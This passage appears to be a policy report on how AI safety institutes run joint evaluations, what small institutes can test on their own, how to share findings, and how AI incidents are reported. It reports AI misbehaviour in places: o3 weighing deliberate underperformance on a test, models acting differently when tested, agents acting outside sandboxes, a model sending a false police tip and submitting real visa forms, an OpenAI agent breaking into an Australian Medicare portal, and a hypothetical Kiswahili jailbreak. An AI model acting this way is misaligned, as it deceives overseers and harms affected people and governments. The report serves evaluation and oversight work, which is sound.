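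In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models through 119 hacking tasks, usually with ten attempts at each. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the logs. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts on the easier set of tasks and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

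Dividing the analysis among institutes may also have made errors easier to miss. The detailed results show that greater randomness hurt the model labelled E and left F mostly unaffected, but the report's list of key findings reverses the two. UK AISI's website summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

Adan and colleagues use these exercises to argue that an institute can contribute a great deal to an evaluation and still have little control over it. They look at power, access, adequacy and independence.

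They divide power into two parts. Design authority is control over what gets tested, how evaluators score it and how they interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. They also distinguish setting an evaluation's rules from contributing content under someone else's rules. Kenya's fraud tasks were contributed content, since Singapore provided the scoring and ran the tests.

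Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, such as how long they last, whether the provider can withdraw them, and whether the evaluator runs the models itself or receives someone else's outputs. Adequacy means technical rigour and fit with the place where people will use the model. Independence is the ability to choose what to test, publish the findings, and repeat and continue the work without the provider's approval.

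The two kinds of power combine into four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | Kenya in the February and July 2025 exercises |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody because no models are run | The African-language benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench |
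| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda, Lelapa AI in South Africa |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in the July 2025 exercise |

Three researchers independently applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and resolved disagreements by discussion. They classified four as extractive. Two of these are Kenya's parts in the joint tests. In the third, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study run from Barcelona, and the ten African co-authors were credited only with collecting images. All the analysis ran in Spain on one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware can't explain the division of work. In the fourth, Georgia Tech and Google Research tested medical models on African herbal remedies without any author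 from an African institution.

Five projects count as dependent innovation. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, used its own evaluation design, but it tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked there. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support. Two others, a Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark and a Rwandan review of AI in universities, ran no models, so their place in this group is provisional.

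The remaining three have constrained independence. Sunbird AI used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of high-end computing. A South African university team built SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets, using its own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Lelapa AI depended on free credits that Microsoft could withdraw. Adan and colleagues rate independence as high only for Sunbird and SAfriSenti, and no higher than partial for any team that controlled only the design.

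They define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so some of this result follows from the definition, as they acknowledge. Twelve projects are also too few to establish a general rule. Checking whether the same division appears among institutes that aren't short of money is more informative, so they coded the role of every Network member.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
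|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Gave advice | Absent |
| Japan | Not named | Led, ran models | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Added measures, ran models |
| France | Not named | Supplied a test set | Supplied tasks, ran models |
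| South Korea | Not named | Translated and annotated | Designed variations, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Gave advice | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |
| Kenya | Not named | Annotated | Wrote tasks, translated and annotated |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya moved from annotating responses in February to designing tasks in July, but no report records it running a model. Of the four institutes that helped design the July exercise without leading it, only Kenya has no recorded model runs. Canada has none either, so national income alone doesn't explain the pattern.

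Whether a country builds frontier models does not explain how the work is divided either. Singapore has no frontier developer, yet it co-led the pilot and led or co-led a strand of each of the two later exercises. It provided the platform, wrote the annotation guides and did most of the joint analysis, and that work gave it most of the control over the rules. The United States, the only frontier state in the Network, co-led only the pilot and did not take part in the third exercise.

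### How far the critique holds

The published reports are fairly good evidence of who did what, but weaker evidence of who had authority. Adan and colleagues point out that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully, and that some roles may have gone unreported. The pilot report does not name the members that gave advice. Documents also cannot show whether Kenya asked to run models and was refused, preferred to leave this to Singapore, or never discussed it. Interviews could settle that, and Adan and colleagues plan to conduct them.

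Canada's position is hard to interpret for the same reason. It is a rich country with its own AI industry and could very likely have run a model of Gemma 2's size. Adan and colleagues treat its role as evidence that the organisation of joint tests matters as well as scarcity. But Canada may have chosen to concentrate on languages, which would be a sensible use of a small team's time. The documents fit both explanations.

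Adan and colleagues also observe that, in the July exercise, automated scoring worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and the February results are another reason to be cautious about drawing that conclusion. In February, the judge performed worst in Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. No Indian institute supported the Telugu and Hindi testing in July, but the judges may have scored these languages poorly simply because they had less training in them.

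We think "extractive" is too harsh a word for Kenya's role, especially compared with the Barcelona study. Kenyan staff co-authored both reports and wrote the Kiswahili analysis in each. They learned how particular models fail in a language used in Kenyan schools, clinics and banks, and within about five months they had moved on to writing tasks and reading agents' logs. With enough computing power and staff time, Kenya could repeat the multilingual test, because Singapore put the datasets and scoring on a public platform and anyone can download the models. Adan and colleagues say the records give Kenya no right to repeat it, but in practice Kenya doesn't need one. The July exercise is harder to repeat because one of the agents was a closed model.

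The main criticism still holds, however, because the exercises were meant to teach institutes how to test. Many of the most useful lessons came from problems in running the models, such as answers cut off too early, mislabelled files and broken tools. An institute that receives finished outputs can study some of these problems in the logs, as Kenya did, but gets no practice in fixing them.

Kenya also depends on others to organise the next test. Adan and colleagues say it has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but they found no sign of dedicated computing power. No new joint exercise has been published since July 2025, so Kenya's staff may have had few chances to use what they learned.

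### Changing the division of work

The easiest improvement would be for each institute to rerun the tasks it contributed. Kenya could run its ten fraud tasks in Kiswahili on an open-weight model, using Singapore's software and settings, and compare its results with Singapore's. Japan and Australia did something similar with whole languages in February. A Kenyan rerun would cost little, give Kenyan staff the practice they lack, and provide a second set of results like the set that exposed Singapore's error in the pilot.

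Adan and colleagues go further and propose giving every participant model access and computing power directly, under written, multi-year terms. None of the company credit programmes they examined offers long-term access that renews automatically, and a company that provides free computing credits may later have its own models tested. A grant for buying cloud time would be safer because the supplier could not withdraw it at will. Access to a closed model would still require its developer's agreement.

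They also want each participant to lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. This would answer the complaint about design most directly, but it could make results harder to compare. Reviewers already struggled to apply a single scoring guide consistently, and with up to ten guides nobody could tell whether a difference came from the language or the scoring. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the common scoring and let the leading institute add its own alongside it. Kenya could then report where the common scoring misses something that matters locally, and its results would still be comparable with other countries'.

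The AI judges need checking in each language before an exercise relies on them. Native speakers could mark a sample first, and people could do all the scoring in languages where the judge's marks differed from theirs too often. The two judges would have failed such a check in Kiswahili in July, when Kenya's reviewers disagreed with them in nearly 40% of cases. These checks and the extra scoring would mean more work for institutes such as Kenya's, so they should come with funding for reviewers.

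Finally, Adan and colleagues ask that participants be free to publish separately and to keep using the datasets and tools they helped build. The July reports credit Kenya as an author but do not record any right for it to rerun the test or reuse the materials. Putting these rights in writing would take almost no effort.

A small institute can get some of the skills it lacks from outside organisations. Australia, which ran models in both 2025 exercises, drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the July test, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Kenya could do the same with groups such as Sunbird AI in neighbouring Uganda, which trains and tests its own speech models.

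## What a small institute can measure on its own

A small institute can run tests without waiting for another joint exercise. With three or four staff, a customer account and a few thousand dollars for computing, it can measure how often a model answers a given kind of question badly, and whether the model does worse in one language than in another. It can also show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one clear success is enough. It can rarely rule out such a capability, because a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong tools or stopped too early.

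### From a decision to a set of logs

The Network wrote its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), partly for new testing bodies. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often a second AI model, scores the answers. It builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, and describes the steps of a test in the order evaluators would carry them out.

According to UK AISI, the French institute INESIA suggests beginning an evaluation by working out who will use the result and which results would change what they do next. Suppose an East African health ministry is deciding whether clinics may use a chatbot in Kiswahili as well as English. The ministry might plan to postpone the Kiswahili version if it gives acceptable answers much less often than the English one. If the ministry would launch it regardless, a small institute should spend its time on something else.

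Next, the institute chooses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. The Network advises reading the questions and avoiding benchmarks on which all the best models score near the top, since those benchmarks no longer distinguish between the models. A translated American medical exam would suit the ministry badly. Its multiple-choice questions would measure what a model knows, but the ministry needs to know what advice the model gives, specifically about the illnesses that local patients have.

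The protocol sets out how to word the prompts, how many times to ask each one and how to score the answers. The institute should score every model the same way, but it can vary the wording between models if it wants to measure each one's best performance. It should record which company hosts the model, because some hosts run compressed versions that perform worse.

Before the final run, testers try different instructions and settings, a step called elicitation. They use questions that will not count towards the final score, because tuning on the scored questions could produce instructions that work only for those questions. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. That would be difficult for a small institute, which would need roughly 900 to 1,300 questions in total to keep 265 for the final score. But the Network calls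 the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute numbers usually matter more, so 50 tuning questions may be enough for a simple test.

The institute should first run a few questions to catch faults before paying for the full run. It should also keep complete logs, because reading them can change what a score means. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks on one airline customer-service benchmark. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent may show a dangerous skill and still fail the task, so the score alone can hide the danger. It also cites a case, visible only in the model's reasoning, in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a capability test before answering honestly.

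The guidance leaves out much of what a small institute would want to do, including writing new tests, testing model safeguards, testing agents and interpreting results. The Network also treats it as an open question which steps evaluators should put first when money is short. The European Commission (2026) compares different kinds of evaluation, and lighter and heavier versions of each. A small institute could make similar comparisons, such as whether to spend its next $1,000 on more questions or on a second reviewer.

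### The work that free software saves

Much of the software needed to test models is now free. UK AISI's Inspect, released in May 2024, puts questions to a model, scores the answers and keeps the logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that Apollo said would have taken it months to build. Singapore's Moonshot is a similar tool that also includes public benchmarks.

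In June 2026 the British institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that serious testing needs in addition to Inspect. It explains how to isolate untrusted code, control spending on model providers, give researchers the machines and data they need, and host very large open-weight models.

These tools probably reduce the set-up time for a simple question-and-answer test from months to days. They save less time on agent tests, because somebody still has to maintain the isolated environment, and even UK AISI has had agents act outside one. People also still have to check whether a translated prompt sounds natural and whether any medical advice suits a rural clinic.

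### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the institute gives the chatbot 100 prompts in each language, and reviewers accept 83 of the English answers and 73 of the Kiswahili ones. This 10-point gap is similar to the bigger gaps in the Network's multilingual exercise. However, the prompts are only a sample of what patients might ask, and another 100 would have produced different scores.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the score. For a share p of n prompts, the usual approximation is:

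p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 75.6% to 90.4% for English and 64.3% to 81.7% for Kiswahili. The two ranges overlap, but overlapping ranges do not rule out a real difference. The institute needs an interval for the gap itself, which combines the uncertainty in both scores:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.73 × 0.27/100) = 0.10 ± 0.114

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 21.4 points in favour of English to 1.4 points in favour of Kiswahili. This range includes zero, so the test does not establish that the chatbot is worse in Kiswahili. It also does not show that the two versions are equally good, because a 20-point gap fits the results as well as no gap. A cautious ministry could reasonably postpone the Kiswahili version and ask for a larger test.

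How much larger depends on the power the institute wants, meaning the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a true gap of this size, that requires:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.73 × 0.27)/0.10² ≈ 265 prompts per language

With 100 prompts per language, the test would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a real 10-point gap. Detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly 1,000 prompts per language.

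The institute can manage with fewer if it uses the same prompts in both languages. Some questions are hard in any language, and comparing the two answers to each question removes much of that variation. Suppose both answers were acceptable for 68 prompts, only the English one for 15, only the Kiswahili one for 5, and neither for 12. The totals are still 83 and 73, but the interval for the gap is now:

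0.10 ± 1.96 × √((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²)/100) = 0.10 ± 0.085

The interval for the gap now runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points, so the same two scores do establish a difference. About 150 paired prompts would give 80% power to detect a gap of this size. Pairing helps only if the model tends to fail on the same questions in both languages. If the verdicts had differed on 30 prompts instead of 20, the interval would again have included zero.

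Asking each of 100 questions five times evens out random variation in the model's answers, but it is not equivalent to asking 500 different questions. Adding questions also won't correct biased scoring. If an AI judge is too lenient in Kiswahili, a bigger test will make the result more precise but no less wrong. The Network advises checking the judge's scores against human scores on a representative sample, and UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page includes a statistical framework for doing so.

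Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 100 prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 similar questions from the public would produce about 300 dangerous answers.

### What the language test would cost

The computing is cheap, even with an expensive model. Falcon Internet gives the price of GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the institute asks 265 questions in two languages, five times each, it gets 2,650 answers. At 300 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, this would cost about $140. Using the same model to judge the answers might add $105, if it reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each. Longer reasoning could triple the total, but it would still be under $1,000.

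Staff time costs far more than computing. Checking 265 translations at five minutes each takes about 22 hours. If two reviewers each score one answer per question in both languages, at three minutes an answer, they need 53 hours between them. An engineer might need one or two weeks to set up and run the test, and analysis and writing might take another one or two weeks. The total is four to six weeks of work, or $8,000 to $12,000 if a week of staff time costs $2,000. These assumptions are rough, but staff time would still cost more than computing even if they changed considerably.

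Shortened versions of well-known benchmarks can save money too. Researchers cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The method uses earlier models' results to pick the most informative questions, so it is little help with a test the institute has just written.

### When a weak result comes from a weak test

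GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much elicitation matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that gives a model its tasks and tracks its progress. With the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting for reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest. With the other, which used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 98.0% at the low setting and 99.9% at its best.

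An institute that had used only the standard harness at low effort would have concluded that the model was bad at these games. The better harness required know-how more than access, because it did not depend on seeing the model's internal workings. In a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, the same mistake could lead an institute to report a dangerous model as harmless. That could be worse than not testing, because officials might relax their precautions.

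The problem grows as models take on longer tasks, because a faulty set-up has more chances to stop a capable model. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent publishing an iPhone app lost track of login details it had already received, then recovered once a person prompted it. Without the prompt, testers might have concluded that it couldn't log in.

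Long tasks also use more tokens. In the Network's July 2025 exercise, raising the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference. But *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance on UK AISI's simulated networks was still rising at 100 million tokens. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but a limit that was generous in 2025 may now be far too low.

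*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that testing should match the resources available to the attackers the developer is worried about. This seems the right standard, but a demanding one. A small institute may be able to match a lone amateur, but not a foreign intelligence agency. The developer also lists fine-tuning among its methods, and an institute with only black-box access cannot do that.

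Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and their outputs do not always show that they have detected it. Apollo Research, working with AVERI, has argued for white-box access for this reason, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

A small institute should describe a negative result narrowly, for example "The model solved none of 20 tasks with these tools, 5 million tokens and three attempts each." That result does not show that the model cannot hack. The institute can also rerun a test for which the developer has published a score. If its own score is much lower, its set-up is probably at fault.

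### What demanding tests cost

Costs vary widely when a test involves agents. The figures below for GAIA, PaperBench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, and those for ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize. The last row is from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

| Test | What the cost covers | Computing cost |
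|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent doing a set of general tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra at one setting | $17,332 to $49,791 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |
| Zero Energy, a simulated company network | GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack | About $50 |

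Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are unreliable. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. A hospital buying an agent should care about the lower figure, but someone worried about hackers should care more about whether any attempt succeeds, since an attacker can keep trying.

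The $50 figure for Zero Energy leaves out nearly all of the test's real cost. Experts spent five months building the network, which UK AISI designed with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberately planted way in, so the testers also needed the skill to recognise attacks they had not foreseen. UK AISI expected the network to resist models for some time, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so testers can no longer use it to tell which of the two is better. A small institute could not keep replacing tests at that rate.

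Showing that a model fails is also likely to cost more than showing that it succeeds, because a model that gets stuck may use its whole token allowance. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, a failed attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost at least $1,000, and ten such failures at least $10,000, before any discount for repeated input.

Comparing a model with people makes an evaluation more expensive. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 per 90-minute session, so it must have spent at least $57,500 on participants.

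A small institute can run some tests more cheaply by waiting. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. A small institute could therefore afford to test for last year's most advanced skills in this year's cheap models, which more people can use. It would learn little about new dangers in the latest models, for which it would do better to rely on a larger institute's results.

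### Where local testers have the advantage

Large institutes cover a limited number of languages. UK AISI says its RealityTest benchmark, which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks, covers five. Kenya alone has dozens of languages. Local staff can write health questions the way patients would ask them, including slang and switches between languages, instead of translating English sentences. They can also tell when a fluent answer is wrong for the country, such as one that recommends an unlicensed medicine or gives the wrong emergency number.

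A local institute may also be better placed to test the systems that people use. Most evaluation research has focused on models, but people usually use a model through an application built on it, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out. The application adds its own instructions, documents, filters and tools, any of which can make a good model give bad advice. According to UK AISI, the Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems but have not agreed on how to do it.

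A government that buys such a system can obtain more access than an ordinary customer. The health ministry could write inspection rights into its contract and give the institute the chatbot's instructions, the medical documents it relies on and, with privacy protection, a sample of real questions. Much of this belongs to the ministry or its supplier, so the company that built the underlying model would have little control over whether it is shared.

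Local material is also a good source of private test questions. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score well by recalling the answers, a problem called contamination. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that CAISI found a DeepSeek model competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but worse on a set that CAISI had held back. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but 39.0% on a version that used software flaws from the previous three months. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, but anyone who had seen only the 100% would still have overestimated the model.

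A small institute could write 300 questions from recent court rulings, clinic guidelines and benefit rules. If each question takes half an hour to write and a colleague 15 minutes to check, the set would take about six weeks of work. Keeping the questions private is harder, because testing a closed model means sending them to the company that hosts it. The institute can ask for a contract that bars the company from storing the questions or training on them. It should also hold back part of the set for later models, and run open-weight models on its own machines.

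## What safety information countries can exchange, and with whom

Sharing the details of much of what institutes know can help another country test a model or protect itself, but it can also help an attacker or damage a developer's trust in the institute. Test questions present a similar problem, because a small institute may keep them private so that no developer can train on them, even though other evaluators would like to have them.

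### Sorting test results and methods

When the Network first met in November 2024, its members promised to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tried to work out what "as appropriate" should mean for the British and American institutes, which had more inside information than the other members.

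Thurnherr sorts information by whether it is proprietary, like a company's account of how it trained a model, and whether a leak could harm security, either by helping someone build more capable models or by making existing ones easier to misuse. If neither is true, the institute should share the information with the whole Network. If either is true, it should hold the information back for now, though it might still tell a close ally. In the remaining cases, where at least one is unclear, it has to use its judgement.

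| Thurnherr's tier | Answers to the two questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | No to both | Lessons from running an institute, standards for evaluations, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | At least one unclear, neither yes | Unfinished research, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed test methods, test results shared after a model's release |
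| "High trust": close allies at most | Yes to at least one | Test results shared before release, early access to a model, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on frontier companies |

A test result can change tiers over time. Before a model's release, competitors could learn about the model from a leak, and the developer might then stop cooperating with the institute. After the release there is less to leak, although the developer may still object to a detailed account of its model's faults.

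In Thurnherr's framework, Britain and the United States would gain from sharing because companies would face fewer conflicting demands from different governments, developers would have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards, and more institutes could contribute to the research. The framework leaves out most of what the receiving country gains. A warning that kept a Kenyan hospital from buying a faulty chatbot would bring the United States little except goodwill, so an American official who applied the framework strictly would accept almost no risk to send it.

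The framework also needs updating, as Thurnherr expected. It treats Britain as a supplier of inside information, but in September 2026 Britain, like any other recipient, had to wait for American agencies. Much of the first tier is now public, including Inspect and the Network's guide to automated evaluations, so the remaining disagreements are mostly about the other two tiers. Thurnherr pointed out that an institute that can legally compel developers to cooperate has less reason to worry about annoying them. The EU's AI Office has had that power since August 2026, although the AI Act also requires it to protect trade secrets.

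The Canadian institute proposes deciding what to share based on who will receive it, rather than on the type of information. Its July 2026 proposal, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, describes three audiences. The public should learn the test's purpose and method, the model version tested and how uncertain the results are. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities, to fix the model.

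Evaluators can also describe a dangerous dataset without releasing it. For example, they could publish how they wrote and checked a set of questions about biological weapons, perhaps with some artificial examples, and share the real questions only with vetted recipients who need them.

The two proposals differ on how far to trust the Network. Applying Thurnherr's questions would keep a working jailbreak from most members, because a leak would clearly help attackers. The Canadian institute names the Network's members among those who could receive one securely. The difference may partly be because Thurnherr was advising the institutes with the most information to give away. The Canadian proposal doesn't say who would check that all ten members can store such material safely. Until someone has checked, Thurnherr's caution seems reasonable for the most dangerous findings.

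### One finding and its recipients

Suppose Kenya's institute finds a way of wording requests in Kiswahili that gets a popular American model to answer dangerous questions it refuses in English. The case is invented, but the Network's multilingual exercise found that model safeguards vary between languages. The table shows one way to apply the two proposals to this case.

| Part of the finding | Thurnherr's sorting | Canadian proposal |
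|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts and scoring method | Share by default | Public |
| How often the model gave a dangerous answer | Case by case | Public, if the description gives no clue to the method |
| The wording that works | Close allies at most | The developer, and trusted institutes under controls |
| The dangerous answers themselves | Close allies at most | The developer, and vetted recipients who need them |

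Neither proposal gives much detail on the order of release. Kenya should probably tell the developer first and agree on a publication date. Security researchers do this when they find a flaw in ordinary software, and they often give the developer 90 days before publishing. During that time, a few other institutes could check whether the same approach works in their own languages, since the fault may also occur outside Kiswahili. Once the developer has fixed the model, Kenya could publish the failure rate and a general description of the problem.

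If the model is open-weight, waiting for a fix makes less sense, because the fix won't reach copies people have already downloaded. The method is also less useful to a skilled attacker, who could fine-tune the safeguards away. Kenya would probably do more good by warning the companies that run the model in East Africa, which can add their own filters.

Both proposals could leave out Tanzania, where Kiswahili is the national language. Tanzania does not belong to the Network, and it is not obviously a close ally of any institute likely to have the details. Tanzanian officials need to know that the model's refusals are unreliable in Kiswahili, which uses to suspend, and when to expect a correction. They don't need the working prompts. Kenya could send this information as soon as it had confirmed the finding. The message would tell an attacker which language to try, but that risk is fairly small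 compared with the risk of leaving a neighbouring government uninformed.

### Whether institutes withhold the most useful information

The Tanzanian case partly answers the common-sense objection that these schemes release what is harmless and withhold what other countries need most. A government deciding whether to suspend a chatbot needs the test result, and it can usually act without knowing the method.

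An institute that wants to run its own test needs the wording. Without it, Singapore cannot find out whether Malay has the same weakness, and nobody can check Kenya's result. Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In the Network's 2024 pilot, the participants discovered Singapore's scoring error only because they had shared their code and logs. This is a good reason to give the method to at least one other institute, even if the other eight never see it.

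The objection is strongest for results obtained before a model's release. Suppose American testers learn that an unreleased model can find serious flaws in software that hospitals use worldwide. If only close allies are told, hospitals in other countries may learn of the danger at the same time as criminals. American officials said they delayed Britain's access in September 2026 to protect US systems, and every country that runs the same software has the same interest in protecting its own.

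Circulating a list of the flaws would be reckless, but the testers could report each flaw to the company that makes the software. That company could then send a fix to all its customers without explaining how the flaw was found. The American institute could also tell other governments to expect a model with much stronger hacking skills in about six weeks and to install updates promptly. That warning would reveal something about the developer's plans, but not how to attack a hospital. Pre-release results are useful largely because they come early, so a short warning before release may be more useful than a full report afterwards.

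A government that receives a warning without supporting evidence has to rely on the sender's word, and acting on a false warning costs money. The sender can make its warnings easier to trust by stating how confident it is in each one and later reporting whether the danger was real.

### Who notices an incident first

Incident reports, unlike test results, describe what a model has already done. Thurnherr would share definitions of an incident by default but puts detailed reports of cyberattacks on frontier companies in the most restricted tier. That restriction makes sense when the company is the victim, because the report may show how to steal its models, but it makes less sense when a company's model has affected somebody else, who needs the details to respond.

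People in the country where the damage occurs often see the first signs. Most people who use American models live outside the United States, and an AI agent with internet access can reach a server in any country. A Kenyan clinic might notice a pattern of bad advice in Kiswahili long before the model's developer did, and local police might be the first to see a new kind of fraud. But they may not know that an AI model was responsible, and they usually cannot see its logs.

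*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two incidents in which an organisation received something false from an AI model without knowing where it came from, and the developer was the first to understand what had happened. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August.

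### The breach of an Australian health portal

Australia had less information because its systems did not detect the intrusion. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an agent had to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual model safeguards. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

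The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. According to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's data as non-sensitive and said there was no evidence of a wider compromise. He said the agent might also have affected three other government websites, but did not confirm it. Reuters said the case may be the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

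The direct harm was therefore small, but it took three months for the news to reach the Australian officials responsible for AI safety.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's first message to Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the message to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

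OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. It had begun the review after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

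OpenAI then sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read it the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents, cites the Guardian as saying that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, while he was in New York.

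In a second case, OpenAI told New South Wales on 1 October that a model had taken unpublished fire statistics from the state's parks service. State officials believed this had also happened in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

A law that set a deadline starting at discovery would have shortened only the 29 days in the middle of the table. Those days mattered because the flaw in the government website still existed in mid-September, and for about a month OpenAI knew about it while the Australian government didn't. Shortening the first 54 days would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely, or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself. Australia could have shortened the last nine days.

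The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* blames both OpenAI and the government. It describes the speed and manner of OpenAI's notice as inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, and that uncertainty about the incident's novelty delayed wider discussion of it.

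Australia had its own AI Safety Institute by 2026, but the institute did not help it learn of the breach any sooner. A country with a well-staffed emergency contact could have reacted faster, even without a testing body.

### Existing ways of reporting an incident

Several reporting systems already cover some incidents, but none clearly requires a developer to tell a foreign government promptly when its model has caused problems in that country.

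| Channel | Who reports to whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | Any government or organisation that adopts it | It provides a format but creates no duty to report |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to warn countries outside the EU |
| US task force rule | AI companies report to American officials | No stated penalties, and no clear duty to foreign governments |
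| Cyber emergency teams | Anyone who finds a flaw or attack can contact the affected country's team | Little experience of harm that does not involve hacking |

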